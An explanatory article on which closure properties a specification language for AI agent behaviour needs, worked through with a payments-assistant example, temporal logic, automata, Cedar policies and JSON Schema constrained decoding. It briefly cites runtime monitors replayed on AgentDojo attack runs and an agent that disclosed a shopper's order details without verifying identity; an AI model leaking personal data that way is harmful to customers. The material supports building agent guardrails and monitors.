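# Which closure properties a language for specifying AI behaviour needs

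## What is a closure property of a specification language?

A specification language is a notation for stating which behaviours of a system are acceptable. It is closed under an operation if applying that operation to things the language can express always gives something the language can express. Similarly, the whole numbers are closed under addition, because the sum of two whole numbers is a whole number, but not under division, because 1 divided by 2 is not a whole number.

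Closure matters for AI systems when more than one party sets the rules. For example, a bank, a regulator and a customer may each write rules for a language-model agent with access to a payment system. Someone then has to combine those rules, check the agent against them and stop it when it is about to break one. Each of these tasks applies operations to rules. When closure fails, the result is a requirement that the language can't express, so an engineer has to loosen a rule, tighten it or change languages.

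### Traces and properties

A trace is a finite or infinite record of what a system does, step by step. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) includes user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results in the trace, but leaves out the model's internal reasoning. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) includes only the tool calls, each with its name, arguments, result and position. The choice matters because a rule can only concern what the trace contains.

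A property is the set of traces that a requirement allows, so a stricter requirement gives a smaller set. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) uses this definition for concurrent programs. A program has a property when all its executions belong to the set. Executions in that paper are always infinite, and a program that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever. Each formula of a specification language denotes one property, so the language expresses a family of properties, and closure is a fact about that family.

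### The payments assistant

Suppose an assistant makes payments for a bank's customers under three rules. The bank says "no transfer before authentication", the regulator says "every transfer is eventually logged", and the customer says "after I revoke access, nothing is sent". The trace records which of five facts hold at each step: *auth*, *transfer*, *log*, *revoke* and *send*. A transfer counts as a send, but an entry in the bank's own log does not.

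Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced for reasoning about programs in 1977, can express all three. Its formulas follow the grammar

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

where p is one of the recorded facts. X φ ("next") means that φ holds at the following step. φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds now or at some later step, and that φ holds at every step before then. The other operators are abbreviations: F φ ("eventually") is true U φ, G φ ("always") is ¬F¬φ, and the weak until φ W ψ is G φ ∨ (φ U ψ), which drops the demand that ψ ever happens. The rules become:

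- bank: ¬transfer W auth
- regulator: G(transfer → F log)
- customer: G(revoke → G ¬send)

All three shapes are standard. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* lists them as precedence, response and absence after an event. According to the lecture slides *SPECS Patterns*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett compiled that catalogue after examining over 500 temporal specifications. The shapes also appear in work on AI agents. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) enforce "authenticate before accessing data" and describe a customer-service agent that, under a different guardrail, disclosed a shopper's order details without first confirming who was asking. Elkoussy and Perez use G(search → F cite), which has the same form as the regulator's rule.

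Writing the rules as formulas fixes details that the English leaves open. If the bank's formula used U instead of W, it would also require somebody to authenticate eventually. The customer's formula makes revocation permanent. If access can be restored, the catalogue's "after Q until R" variant fits better: G((revoke ∧ ¬grant) → (¬send W grant)), where *grant* is a sixth fact. The bank's formula doesn't specify who must authenticate, whereas the rule that Kamath and colleagues enforce requires the authenticated user to be the owner of the order.

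### Operations on properties

Six operations cover most of what merging, checking and enforcing involve. P and Q stand for properties.

| Operation | Result | In the payments example |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection, P ∩ Q | Traces that lie in both | The assistant obeys the bank and the regulator |
| Union, P ∪ Q | Traces that lie in at least one | The bank accepts either of two login procedures |
| Complement of P | All traces outside P | Every way of breaking the bank's rule |
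| Projection of P | Traces that lie in P for some values of a hidden variable | What the bank's rule still forbids when the record omits authentication |
| Sequential composition, P · Q | A finite trace from P followed by a trace from Q | A login phase under one rule, then a payment phase under another |
| Parallel composition, P ∥ Q | Traces whose P-variables fit P and whose Q-variables fit Q | A payment module and a logging service run side by side and share *transfer* |

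Sequential composition is concatenation, as Staiger (2025) defines it in *A note on Automatic Baire property*. The first part must be finite, since nothing can follow an infinite trace. Parallel composition reduces to intersection when both properties concern the same variables. Components that rely on assumptions about one another also need contracts.

Projection, the least familiar of the six, can leave a rule that forbids nothing. If *auth* is hidden in the bank's rule, every trace becomes acceptable, because authentication could always have taken place at the first step. Kekatos and colleagues faced a related problem when they replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The runs contain no approval events, and the monitor treated a missing approval as one that never happened, so the rules fired on any risky action. They flagged 70.1% of successful attacks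 and 29.3% of harmless runs. Projecting the approvals away would have flagged nothing. Neither treatment recovers the original rule, because the runs don't record whether approval was given.

### A family small enough to check by hand

Suppose each rule in a language sets one threshold on the amount of a transfer in whole euros, either "at most c" or "at least c". This language is closed under complement, because the opposite of "at most 500" is "at least 501". It is not closed under intersection. If the bank sets "at most 500" and the payment network sets "at least 100", the merged rule allows amounts from 100 to 500, which requires two thresholds.

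The only one-threshold substitute that respects both parties' rules forbids every transfer. Any "at most" rule that allows some transfer also allows one of 0 euros, which breaks the network's rule, and any "at least" rule allows amounts above 500 euros, which breaks the bank's.

If the language can now state both ends of an interval, either of which may be infinite, it is closed under intersection. The intersection of two intervals runs from the larger lower end to the smaller upper end, and is empty if that lower end exceeds that upper end. But the language is no longer closed under complement, because the amounts outside 100 to 500 form two separate intervals. Allowing finite lists of intervals gives a third language, which is closed under union, intersection and complement. Both steps made the language more expressive, but the first lost closure under complement.

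A language that is closed under combining two rules is also closed under combining any finite number, because the rules can be combined one at a time. It may not be closed under combining infinitely many. For example, each of the amounts 1, 3, 5 and so on is an interval by itself, but no finite list of intervals gives exactly the odd numbers. Staiger describes a family of sets of infinite traces that is closed under union, intersection and complement, but not under the union of an infinite sequence of members. A bank that writes one rule per customer, with no limit on the number of customers, could run into this problem.

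Sometimes the operation needs changing. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, study sets that contain infinite traces and every finite prefix that guarantees membership. Suppose each step is either A or B. The traces that start with A form such a set, and so do those that start with B. Their plain union does not, because every infinite trace starts with A or B, so even the empty prefix guarantees membership in the union, but it is in neither set. The family is therefore closed under intersection but not union. Amjad and colleagues define a modified union that adds the missing prefixes.

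### Automata

Algorithms usually work on automata instead of formulas. A finite automaton has finitely many states, some initial and some accepting, and transitions between states that depend on what the current step of the trace contains. It accepts a finite trace if some run ends in an accepting state. A Büchi automaton has the same parts but reads infinite traces, and accepts one if some run visits accepting states infinitely often. The properties that Büchi automata recognise are called omega-regular.

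An automaton with two states is enough for the regulator's rule. *Safety and Liveness on Finite Words* (Geatti, Pessotto and Tonetta, 2025) shows this for a formula of the same shape. The states are "nothing outstanding", which is accepting, and "some transfer awaits its log entry", which is not. An unlogged transfer moves the automaton to the second state, and a log entry moves it back. The automaton accepts a finite trace if it ends in the accepting state, and an infinite trace if it is in that state infinitely often. The bank's rule also takes two states, "not yet authenticated" and "authenticated", both accepting. The "not yet authenticated" state has no transition for a transfer without authentication, so a run that meets one there cannot continue.

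Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, but the converse is false. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) points out that Büchi automata can specify properties that most temporal logics cannot.

### Safety and liveness

The bank's rule and the customer's rule are both safety properties. Whenever a trace violates one of them, some finite prefix already contains the violation, and no continuation can undo it, so a monitor can detect the violation from that prefix. In the notation of Alpern and Schneider's 1985 paper, P is a safety property if every trace σ outside P has a finite prefix α such that αβ is outside P for every infinite continuation β. A single message sent after revocation, for example, violates the customer's rule whatever happens next.

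The regulator's rule is a liveness property, meaning that every finite prefix α has a continuation β with αβ in P. No finite prefix can break the rule, because the assistant can still log any transfers that lack an entry, and no finite prefix can establish that the rule has been kept. Amjad and colleagues make this argument for requests and acknowledgements. It applies directly here because, after any prefix, logging for ever satisfies the rule and transferring for ever without logging violates it. Elkoussy and Perez accordingly leave "eventually" rules out of their online checks and evaluate them when the run is over.

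That last step implicitly replaces infinite traces with finite ones, which can change how a property is classified. Geatti and colleagues use G(p → X q), which in the example could mean "every transfer is logged at the very next step". This is a safety property over infinite traces but not over finite ones, where a record that ends immediately after a transfer violates the formula but can satisfy it after one more step. An agent's session is finite, so its specification has to define whether formulas are read over finite or infinite traces.

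Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. The rule formed by merging the three stakeholder rules is an example. It is not a liveness property, because nothing that happens later can remedy a transfer made without authentication. It is not a safety property either, because no finite prefix can show that a transfer will never be logged. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is still the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L consist of P and everything outside P̄. The intersection of P̄ and L is then P. Suppose some finite prefix had no continuation in L. All its continuations would lie in P̄ but outside P, and removing them from P̄ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P. This contradicts the definition of P̄, so L is a liveness property.

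The theorem concerns arbitrary sets of traces and does not guarantee that a given language can express the two parts. Alpern and Schneider add that it is enough for the language to be closed under complement, intersection and the step from P to P̄. Their 1986 report shows how to perform that step on a deterministic Büchi automaton by deleting the states from which no accepting state is reachable and making all the others accepting.

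For the merged payments rule, the safety part is the bank's rule together with the customer's, and the liveness part is the regulator's rule. This split depends on log entries not counting as sends. Suppose instead that an outside auditor holds the log, so that each entry is a send. If a revocation arrives between a transfer and its log entry, the trace can no longer satisfy the merged rule, because the customer forbids the entry that the regulator requires. The safety part of the merged rule now excludes that sequence of events, although no stakeholder's rule excludes it on its own. Splitting the rules first and then merging their safety parts would miss this exclusion.

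Neither safety properties nor liveness properties are closed under complement. Safety properties are closed under union and intersection, but liveness properties are closed only under union. For example, "from some point on only A happens" and "from some point on only B happens" are both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both, so their intersection is not a liveness property. Gordon Plotkin's topological account of safety and liveness made the decomposition proof possible, but he was unhappy with the definition of liveness for this reason, according to a footnote in the 1985 paper.

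### Four questions about a merged rule

It is easy to run together four questions about the result of an operation.

Is the result expressible? This is closure proper, and the one-threshold language fails it for intersection.

Effective closure is closure together with an algorithm that computes the resulting specification. A language can be closed under an operation without being effectively closed under it. For example, take any set of finite traces over a finite set of possible steps, and add every trace you can get by deleting steps from those traces. Some finite automaton always recognises the enlarged set. But no algorithm can find that automaton from an arbitrary program that lists the original traces, because we could then use the automaton to decide whether the program ever lists anything, which no algorithm can do in general.

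The size of the resulting specification depends on the notation as much as on the closure property. In LTL, complementing a formula adds one negation sign. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, notes that complementing a nondeterministic Büchi automaton can make it exponentially larger, while 2n states are enough for a deterministic one with n states. Translating an LTL formula into a Büchi automaton can also take exponentially many states, so complementing in LTL may only delay the increase in size until translation.

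A specification is realizable if some system can meet it whatever its environment does. The three stakeholder rules are realizable together, because an assistant that never sends anything obeys all of them. Adding a fourth rule, that every payment request eventually leads to a transfer, makes the merged specification unrealizable. A customer may request a payment and never authenticate, and the assistant must then break either the bank's rule or the new one. The merged formula is still expressible, trivial to compute and small, because it is four short formulas joined by "and". Some traces also satisfy it, such as a request followed by authentication, a transfer and a log entry.

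## What does joining rules with "and" require?

Intersection is the first operation that merging needs. A trace obeys the bank, the regulator and the customer only if it lies in all three of their properties, so the intersection of those properties forbids every trace that breaks somebody's rule and no others. The order in which the parties submit their rules doesn't matter, and a new rule can never allow something that an earlier rule forbade.

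Writing the intersection was easy for the payments assistant, because all three rules were LTL formulas and φ ∧ ψ is short for ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ). Writing an intersection is harder when the parties use different languages, and sometimes impossible even when they use the same one.

### Rules in different languages

A bank might draw its login procedure as an automaton while the regulator writes formulas. Zave and Jackson, in *Conjunction as Composition* (1993), worked out how to join such partial specifications. Each one, whatever its notation, denotes the set of things that satisfy it, and all these things come from one common domain. A member of the domain has a universe of individuals and a finite set of predicates on them. Events count as individuals, and a predicate earlier(e, f) puts them in order, so a member can encode a trace. Joining specifications means intersecting their sets. Because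 the members are models of first-order predicate logic, it is equivalent to translate each specification into a logical formula and connect the formulas with "and". The first two payments rules become:

- bank: ∀e (transfer(e) → ∃f (auth(f) ∧ ¬earlier(e, f)))
- regulator: ∀e (transfer(e) → ∃f (log(f) ∧ ¬earlier(f, e)))

Joining rules with "and" only works if the parties mean the same thing by the names they share. Zave and Jackson rename predicates where two specifications clash. If two companies define "manager" differently, the merged specification has a MANAGER-A and a MANAGER-B. A bank that counts standing orders as transfers and a regulator that doesn't would likewise need two separate predicates for "transfer". The opposite mistake is to treat overlapping groups as separate. In a strongly typed language the basic types are disjoint, so a payroll specification about employees and a tax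 specification about taxpayers would describe two groups with no members in common. If "employee" and "taxpayer" are plain predicates instead, the same person can be both.

First-order logic always has "and", so the method settles expressibility for every rule that has a translation. Some rules have none, such as a declaration in Z, a specification notation based on set theory, that a set is finite, which first-order logic cannot express.

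Checking the merged formula is harder than writing it. Zave and Jackson call a set of specifications consistent if some member of the domain satisfies them all. They thought it infeasible to test this on the translated formulas, which were far too large for the tools of 1993. Better tools can't fully solve the problem, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a first-order formula is satisfiable. They preferred checks designed for a particular division of work between languages. In their specification of a telephone switch, one button press might have counted as two operations that the Z part treated as separate. Two conditions were enough to rule this out: no class of events could appear in more than one partial specification, and no partial specification could assign an event of one class to two other classes.

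### Rules that several parties add in turn

Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen (2024), in *Cooperative Specification via Composition Control*, study systems for exchanging data between organisations, where regulators, administrators and data users each contribute fragments to a shared specification. In their example, Amy, an administrator, defines data processing, and Bob, a barrister, defines consent to it. Dan, who wants the data, then adds the facts that he processes Amy's X-rays and that Amy consents. Their specification language, eFLINT, treats both additions alike, although Bob meant that only Amy could give her consent.

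Dan succeeds because joining fragments in this language pools their facts and rules, and a larger pool yields more conclusions, including ones that permit something. If joining were intersection, "Amy consents" would be a property, and adding it would only have excluded the traces in which she doesn't consent.

Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen's remedy is to let a fragment restrict later fragments. They demonstrate it in Datalog, a language of rules that derive facts from other facts. A specification is valid only if the fact *error* does not follow from it. A contributor can add the rule "*error* if anyone knows Dan". If nobody knows Dan yet, this rule leaves the existing conclusions unchanged, but it makes any later fragment invalid if that fragment introduces someone's knowing Dan. Plain Datalog has no negation, so adding rules never removes a conclusion, and no later contributor can cancel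 the ban. Such bans therefore behave as if joined by "and", even though everything else in the specification accumulates.

By their definition, a language gives contributors this kind of control if it has at least one "control triple" of fragments. In a control triple (p₁, p₂, p₃), adding p₂ to p₁ preserves its meaning and validity, and p₃ is compatible with p₁ alone but not with p₁ and p₂ together. In a toy language, fragments are sets of whole numbers, joining is union, the meaning of a set is its largest number, and a set is valid if none of its numbers divides another. Adding {5} to {6} keeps the set valid and its meaning at 6, but {10} can then no longer be added, because 5 divides 10. Ordinary Datalog has no control triples because every program in it is valid.

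### Context-free rules

Some languages have no general way to join two rules with "and", even when both rules are written in the same notation. Context-free grammars are the standard example. A context-free grammar generates strings by repeatedly replacing a symbol with a string, regardless of what surrounds the symbol. Unlike finite automata, such grammars can match opening brackets with closing ones to any depth.

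Suppose a payments session consists of a batch of requests (a), then a batch of approvals (b), then a batch of log entries (c). The bank wants as many approvals as requests. The regulator wants as many log entries as approvals. Each rule has a grammar, in which ε is the empty string and S is the starting symbol:

- bank, all strings aⁿbⁿcᵐ: S → TC, T → aTb | ε, C → cC | ε
- regulator, all strings aᵐbⁿcⁿ: S → AU, A → aA | ε, U → bUc | ε

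The intersection consists of the strings aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and no context-free grammar generates exactly those. Suppose one did, and take the smallest tree that shows how it derives aⁿbⁿcⁿ for some large n. Some path down the tree must contain some symbol R twice, because trees without such a repetition have limited height and yield only strings of limited length. Let the lower R yield w and the upper R yield vwx, so that the whole string is uvwxy. The strings v and x can't both be empty, since replacing the upper R's subtree with the lower one's would then give a smaller tree for the same string.

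Replacing the lower R's subtree with a copy of the upper one's gives a derivation of uvvwxxy, so this string must also have equal numbers of a, b and c in the right order. This means v and x each contain at most one kind of letter, since repeating a string with two kinds would put letters out of order. But then uvvwxxy has more of one or two letters than the original string and no more of the third, which contradicts the requirement that the numbers be equal.

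Pushdown automata, which are finite automata with a stack, recognise exactly the context-free languages. A pushdown automaton can push a marker for each request and pop one for each approval, but this empties the stack and leaves nothing to compare with the log entries. A second stack would solve this, but an automaton with two stacks can simulate any computer program. Joining one context-free rule with any number of finite-automaton rules still gives a context-free rule, because the finite-automaton rules need no stack. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of context-free rules, whether any trace satisfies both.

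### Visible nesting

In 2004 Rajeev Alur and P. Madhusudan described a smaller family, the visibly pushdown languages, that can still describe nesting and is again closed under "and". Every kind of step has a fixed label of call, return or internal. The automaton must push onto its stack on a call, pop on a return and leave the stack alone on an internal step.

Suppose the payments assistant can delegate a task to a sub-agent, which can delegate part of it in turn, with no limit on depth. The bank forbids a task from making a transfer unless that task has itself authenticated. The regulator forbids a task from returning while any of its own transfers lacks a log entry. A finite automaton can't enforce either rule, because it would have to remember something about every unfinished task.

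With a stack, each automaton needs only two states. The bank's automaton tracks whether the current task has authenticated. On a call, it pushes that state onto the stack and starts the new task as "not authenticated". On a return, it pops the caller's state and resumes there. The regulator's automaton does the same with the states "nothing outstanding" and "transfer awaits its log entry", and it has no transition for a return from "transfer awaits its log entry".

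A joint automaton enforces both rules by running their two automata side by side. Each step's label determines whether they push or pop, so their stacks rise and fall together and one stack of pairs can replace them. Since each automaton has two states, the joint automaton has 2 × 2 = 4. With ordinary pushdown automata, one may push at a step where the other pops, so the stacks can't always be merged this way.

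The bank and the regulator in the batch example cannot both use this construction, because comparing requests with approvals requires approvals to be returns, while comparing approvals with log entries requires them to be calls. The parties have to agree on the labels first, much as Zave and Jackson's specifiers have to agree on predicates. Under a fixed labelling, Alur and Madhusudan's family is also closed under union and complement. Complementing starts from a deterministic automaton, and making an n-state automaton deterministic can require about 2^(n²) states.

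### JSON Schema and constrained decoding

Tool calls raise the same problem. An assistant that transfers money outputs text such as {"amount": 250, "currency": "EUR"}. JSON Schema is a common language for specifying which such texts are acceptable. Its keywords *allOf*, *anyOf* and *not* express intersection, union and complement, so the language is closed under all three by design.

Providers can use constrained decoding to force a model's output to fit a schema. A language model writes in small units of text called tokens, and before each one the decoding engine blocks every token that would break the schema. To do this quickly, engines usually compile the schema into a grammar or an automaton beforehand. Many engines support only some schema keywords.

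*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared six engines on roughly 10,000 real schemas, of which 924 used *anyOf*, 756 *allOf* and 670 *not*. It tested engine versions from late 2024, so the table adds newer sources: OpenAI's *Structured outputs* documentation as of August 2026, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation as of October 2026, and a July 2026 comparison by dottxt, a company that has its own decoding engine.

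| Engine | Source | anyOf | allOf | not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Geng and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| llama.cpp | Geng and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Outlines | Geng and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| XGrammar | Geng and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| Gemini | Geng and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | yes, except at the top level | not listed | not listed |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | yes, with limits | yes, but not with references | not listed |
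| dottxt | dottxt | yes | yes | yes |

The Gemini row may be out of date. dottxt's comparison also lists *allOf* and *not* as unsupported in Gemini, but it differs from Geng and colleagues on *anyOf*.

The limits of grammars explain little of this pattern. JSON marks its nesting with brackets, so a schema that constrains only the shape of the output describes a visibly pushdown language, with opening brackets as calls and closing brackets as returns. The intersection of two such languages is also visibly pushdown. Anthropic rejects recursive schemas, so nesting depth is bounded and a finite automaton is enough.

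Outlines did not accept *allOf*, even though it compiles schemas into regular expressions, which describe exactly what finite automata recognise, and that family is closed under intersection. XGrammar and llama.cpp share a grammar notation, as Geng and colleagues note, but only llama.cpp accepted the keyword. XGrammar's failure therefore came from its conversion from JSON Schema, not from the notation. dottxt's documentation lists *allOf* together with recursion of unlimited depth, but this is a vendor's description of its own product.

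Providers mostly give the computation required as the reason. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the company compiles schemas into context-free grammars because finite automata can't handle recursive types, and supports only a subset of JSON Schema to keep performance high. According to Anthropic, each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, and parameters with union types exponentially increase the computation needed for compilation. Anthropic stops compilation after 180 seconds. For Gemini, a user's forum post, *Please document allowed schema complexity*, quotes a warning that the API may reject very large or deeply nested schemas.

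At least one keyword, *uniqueItems*, runs into a limit of context-free grammars. It requires all elements of an array to differ. For an array of three strings made up only of the letter a, with lengths i, j and k, this means i ≠ j, j ≠ k and i ≠ k. A context-free grammar can express any one of these inequalities, but none can express all three at once. None of the six engines accepted *uniqueItems*, which appeared in 117 schemas.

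An engine that doesn't support a keyword can reject the schema or enforce something else. Geng and colleagues tested four engines on 43 categories of the official JSON Schema test suite. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 categories, but in 38 it let through at least one output that the schema forbids. Guidance had compilation errors in 25 categories and let through forbidden outputs in one. OpenAI returns an error for unsupported schemas. When merging rules, an error is better because if the engine silently weakens a party's rule, that party has no reason to look for the problem.

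Developers can often do without *allOf*, since keywords placed together in a schema all apply. The bank's limit of 500 euros and the payment network's minimum of 100 become "minimum": 100, "maximum": 500, which OpenAI accepts. Anthropic supports neither keyword, so developers using it must check even the bank's limit outside the schema. Regular expressions are harder to combine, because a schema can hold only one *pattern* at each place. For this reason, Effect, a TypeScript library, merges compatible patterns into one.

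Even where an engine accepts *allOf*, merging can produce a rule that nothing satisfies or one that exceeds a size limit. Both OpenAI and Anthropic require every object schema to forbid properties that it doesn't name. If the bank's schema requires only an amount and the regulator's requires only a log reference, the merged rule can be written, but under the JSON Schema standard no object satisfies it, since each schema forbids the other's property. Anthropic also allows at most 24 optional parameters across all the strict schemas in a request. Two parties with 13 different optional parameters each would stay within the limit separately but exceed it together, so a language with any such cap isn't closed under "and".

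### Liveness rules

LTL can express the intersection of any two of its properties, but the intersection of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property. Let a mean that the customer's account is locked. A fraud team demands FG a, "eventually always a", and the customer demands FG ¬a, "eventually always not a". Both are liveness properties, but no infinite trace satisfies both. A monitor that watches each rule separately will never find a violation, even though the rules conflict from the start. Someone has to test the combined formula for satisfiability and, if it fails, drop or weaken one rule or rank the two.

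Two liveness properties can also conflict only in part. Suppose the customer instead demands the liveness property auth ∨ FG ¬a, which says that either the first step is an authentication or the account eventually stays unlocked. Joined with FG a, it allows only traces that begin with an authentication and in which the account eventually stays locked. The merged rule therefore requires the first step to be an authentication, which is a safety requirement that neither party wrote.

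The intersection of two liveness properties is again a liveness property if a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise each of them. From any finite prefix, some finite extension takes the first automaton to an accepting state, because the first property is a liveness property. A further extension does the same for the second automaton, and the two can alternate for ever. The resulting trace visits accepting states of both automata infinitely often, so it satisfies both properties. The two-state deterministic Büchi automaton recognises the regulator's rule that every transfer is eventually logged, but no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises "eventually always a".

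## What is "not" needed for?

When the bank, the regulator and the customer only add rules, a language without complement loses nothing, because merging those rules takes only "and". But they also ask whether one rule follows from another, make exceptions, and list what they want to forbid, and these tasks generally use complement.

### Checking whether one rule implies another

Suppose the company that built the payments assistant already enforces "nothing is sent before authentication", or ¬send W auth. The bank wants to know whether this makes its own rule, ¬transfer W auth, unnecessary. It does if the company's property lies inside the bank's. A property L₁ lies inside a property L₂ exactly when L₁ and the complement of L₂ share no trace. *Kofola 1.0* (Alexaj, Havlena et al., 2026) uses this fact to compare Büchi automata.

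The complement of the bank's rule is ¬auth U (transfer ∧ ¬auth), which means that a transfer happens when nobody has yet authenticated. The developer's rule forbids sending anything until someone has authenticated, and a transfer counts as a send, so no trace satisfies both this formula and the developer's rule. The bank's rule therefore follows from the developer's. The check works only if the convention that transfers are sends is stated as G(transfer → send). Without it, a tool would report a trace with a transfer that isn't a send as a counterexample.

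The complement of the bank's two-state automaton has a third state, "violated", which is its only accepting state. An unauthenticated transfer, for which the original has no transition, leads to "violated", and every further step stays there. If this automaton runs side by side with the developer's, no sequence of steps reaches "violated", because the developer's automaton has no transition for the step that would lead there.

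The developer's rule implies the bank's, but not the reverse. A trace whose first step sends an account balance to an unauthenticated user can obey the bank's rule while breaking the developer's. When a check for implication fails, it produces a trace like this one for somebody to inspect.

Such checks are useful when a language model writes the specification. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) checks whether a generated formula complies with given safety rules by testing inclusion between two Büchi automata. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for Cedar, a language for access-control policies. A Cedar policy allows or denies single requests, so it denotes a set of requests instead of a set of traces. Before a model writes the policy, the system fixes "floors", which are sets of requests that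 the policy must allow, and "ceilings", which bound what it may allow. The policy must contain every floor and lie inside every ceiling.

In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, band members and a producer may download an album's tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. They deleted the embargo rule from the finished policy. Cedar's symbolic compiler, which translates policies into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, then returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track.

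An inclusion check complements only its right-hand side. Most of the growth in size occurs in that complement, but Alexaj and colleagues' tool doesn't build all of it. The tool generates states during the search, as they are needed, and stops once they settle the answer.

The left-hand side can therefore come from a family that isn't closed under complement, such as context-free rules or timed automata, which can also measure delays. Context-free rules are closed under union, because a new starting symbol can choose between two grammars. If they were also closed under complement, they would be closed under intersection, since the intersection of two rules is the complement of the union of their complements. The batches of requests, approvals and log entries showed that they are not closed under intersection. We can still check a context-free description of an agent's sessions against a finite-automaton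 rule by complementing the automaton, intersecting it with the grammar, and testing whether the result generates any string, which an algorithm can always decide. If the right-hand side can be any context-free rule, no algorithm works in every case.

### Redundant rules and rival drafts

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) defines a rule as redundant if removing it allows no new behaviours. Testing for this means checking whether the other rules together imply it. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, built such a check for rules of the form "when trigger then response", which lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others write for robots and similar systems.

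One example concerns a robot that helps people get dressed. The first rule requires the robot to open the curtain within 30 minutes if a user who isn't underdressed asks. A second rule requires the robot to signal immediately after such a request, and a third requires it to open the curtain within 20 minutes of signalling. The first rule is redundant, because no trace obeys the other two and breaks it. If the third rule allows 40 minutes instead of 20, such traces exist and the first rule is no longer redundant. Across nine case studies with 233 rules, teams using the tool found 62 issues, including redundancies, conflicts and other defects.

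To test whether a rule is redundant, Feng and colleagues need the rule's complement, which their rule language can't express. Every "when" rule allows a trace with no events, because nothing triggers the rule. The complement excludes that trace, so no "when" rule or set of "when" rules can express it. Feng and colleagues therefore add a second kind of statement, called a fact, which requires a trigger to occur and can also require the response to fail. Stakeholders can write all their obligations without facts, but the tool needs facts to test for redundancy.

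A redundant rule may still be worth keeping. If the bank drops its rule and the developer later relaxes its own, no rule will forbid an unauthenticated transfer.

Testing whether two drafts are equivalent takes two inclusion checks, one in each direction. *Cedar* (2024), the paper describing the policy language, tests equivalence with one formula that is satisfiable exactly when one policy set allows a request that the other doesn't. Any solution gives a request on which they differ.

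Vatsa and colleagues used equivalence to score their system against reference policies in 200 cases. The system's policy permitted exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote policies directly. The system completed 197 cases, so 19 of its policies differed from the reference despite passing every check against their own floors and ceilings. These inclusion checks can't detect a mistake in the floor or ceiling itself.

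### Exceptions

Most exceptions need very little of "not", although they seem to be the most obvious use for it. Feng and colleagues translate "open the curtain within 30 minutes unless the user is underdressed" by adding "and not underdressed" to the trigger. This negates one fact, which the robot reads when the request is made. Cedar's "unless" clause likewise negates a condition on a single request. A language can support this kind of exception without being closed under complement, as Feng and colleagues' rule language does.

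The same is true of many exceptions for the payments assistant. If the customer still wants fraud alerts after revoking access, the rule changes from G(revoke → G ¬send) to G(revoke → G(send → alert)), where *alert* is a new fact. The exception adds only a test on the current step.

It is different when the exception depends on how the session went. Suppose the regulator's new rule is "every transfer is eventually logged, unless a transfer took place before authentication, in which case the assistant eventually files an incident report". Let B be the bank's rule. The exception applies to exactly those traces that break B, so the new rule is

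(B → G(transfer → F log)) ∧ (¬B → F report)

The first half is equivalent to ¬B ∨ G(transfer → F log), which contains the complement of a whole temporal rule, while the second is equivalent to B ∨ F report, which contains no such complement. LTL can express both halves. A language that can express B but not its complement cannot in general express the first half, so its users would have to require log entries in every session or in none.

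The wording "unless … in which case" has more than one reading. According to *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), earlier formalisations of rules for autonomous systems read "unless" as an inclusive "or", which caused logical inconsistencies when exceptions were nested. The paper replaces this reading with an if-then-else. When the condition is temporal, one branch uses the condition and the other uses its complement, so the clearer wording needs complement more often. Contracts have the same structure, since a guarantee applies only if an assumption about the environment holds.

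### From a list of prohibitions to a list of permissions

Stakeholders often find it easier to describe what they don't want than what they do. Feng and colleagues call a rule set insufficient if some trace obeys every rule and still contains the undesirable behaviour. If the bank supplies a list of fraud patterns, checking the rules against it requires only intersection.

Merging a list of prohibitions with other parties' rules, or using it to choose the assistant's next action, requires converting it into a description of what remains allowed. Cedar does this conversion when it evaluates a policy. It allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does, so the policy denotes the union of its permissions intersected with the complement of the union of its prohibitions. Constrained decoding also needs the conversion, because the engine must compute which tokens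 it may still produce.

Permissions and prohibitions can also be written in two different languages. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a gatekeeper with one rulebook for what is allowed and another for what is forbidden. He proves that every exact description of the allowed side has a matching description of the forbidden side if and only if the prohibitive language can express the complement of every set the permissive language can express. This condition is necessary because a norm could allow any set that the permissive language can describe and forbid everything else, which the prohibitive language would then have to describe. If both rulebooks use the same language, the condition means that the language is closed under complement.

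### Complements of safety properties

Safety properties give an example of two matching languages. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) defines a safety property by a set Φ of finite traces. An infinite trace has the property if all its prefixes belong to Φ and breaks it if at least one does not. The paper calls a property of the form "some prefix belongs to a given set" a guarantee property, and *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (2021) calls it co-safety. The complement of a safety property is always a guarantee property, and vice versa, so a permissive language for all safety properties pairs exactly with a prohibitive language for all guarantee properties.

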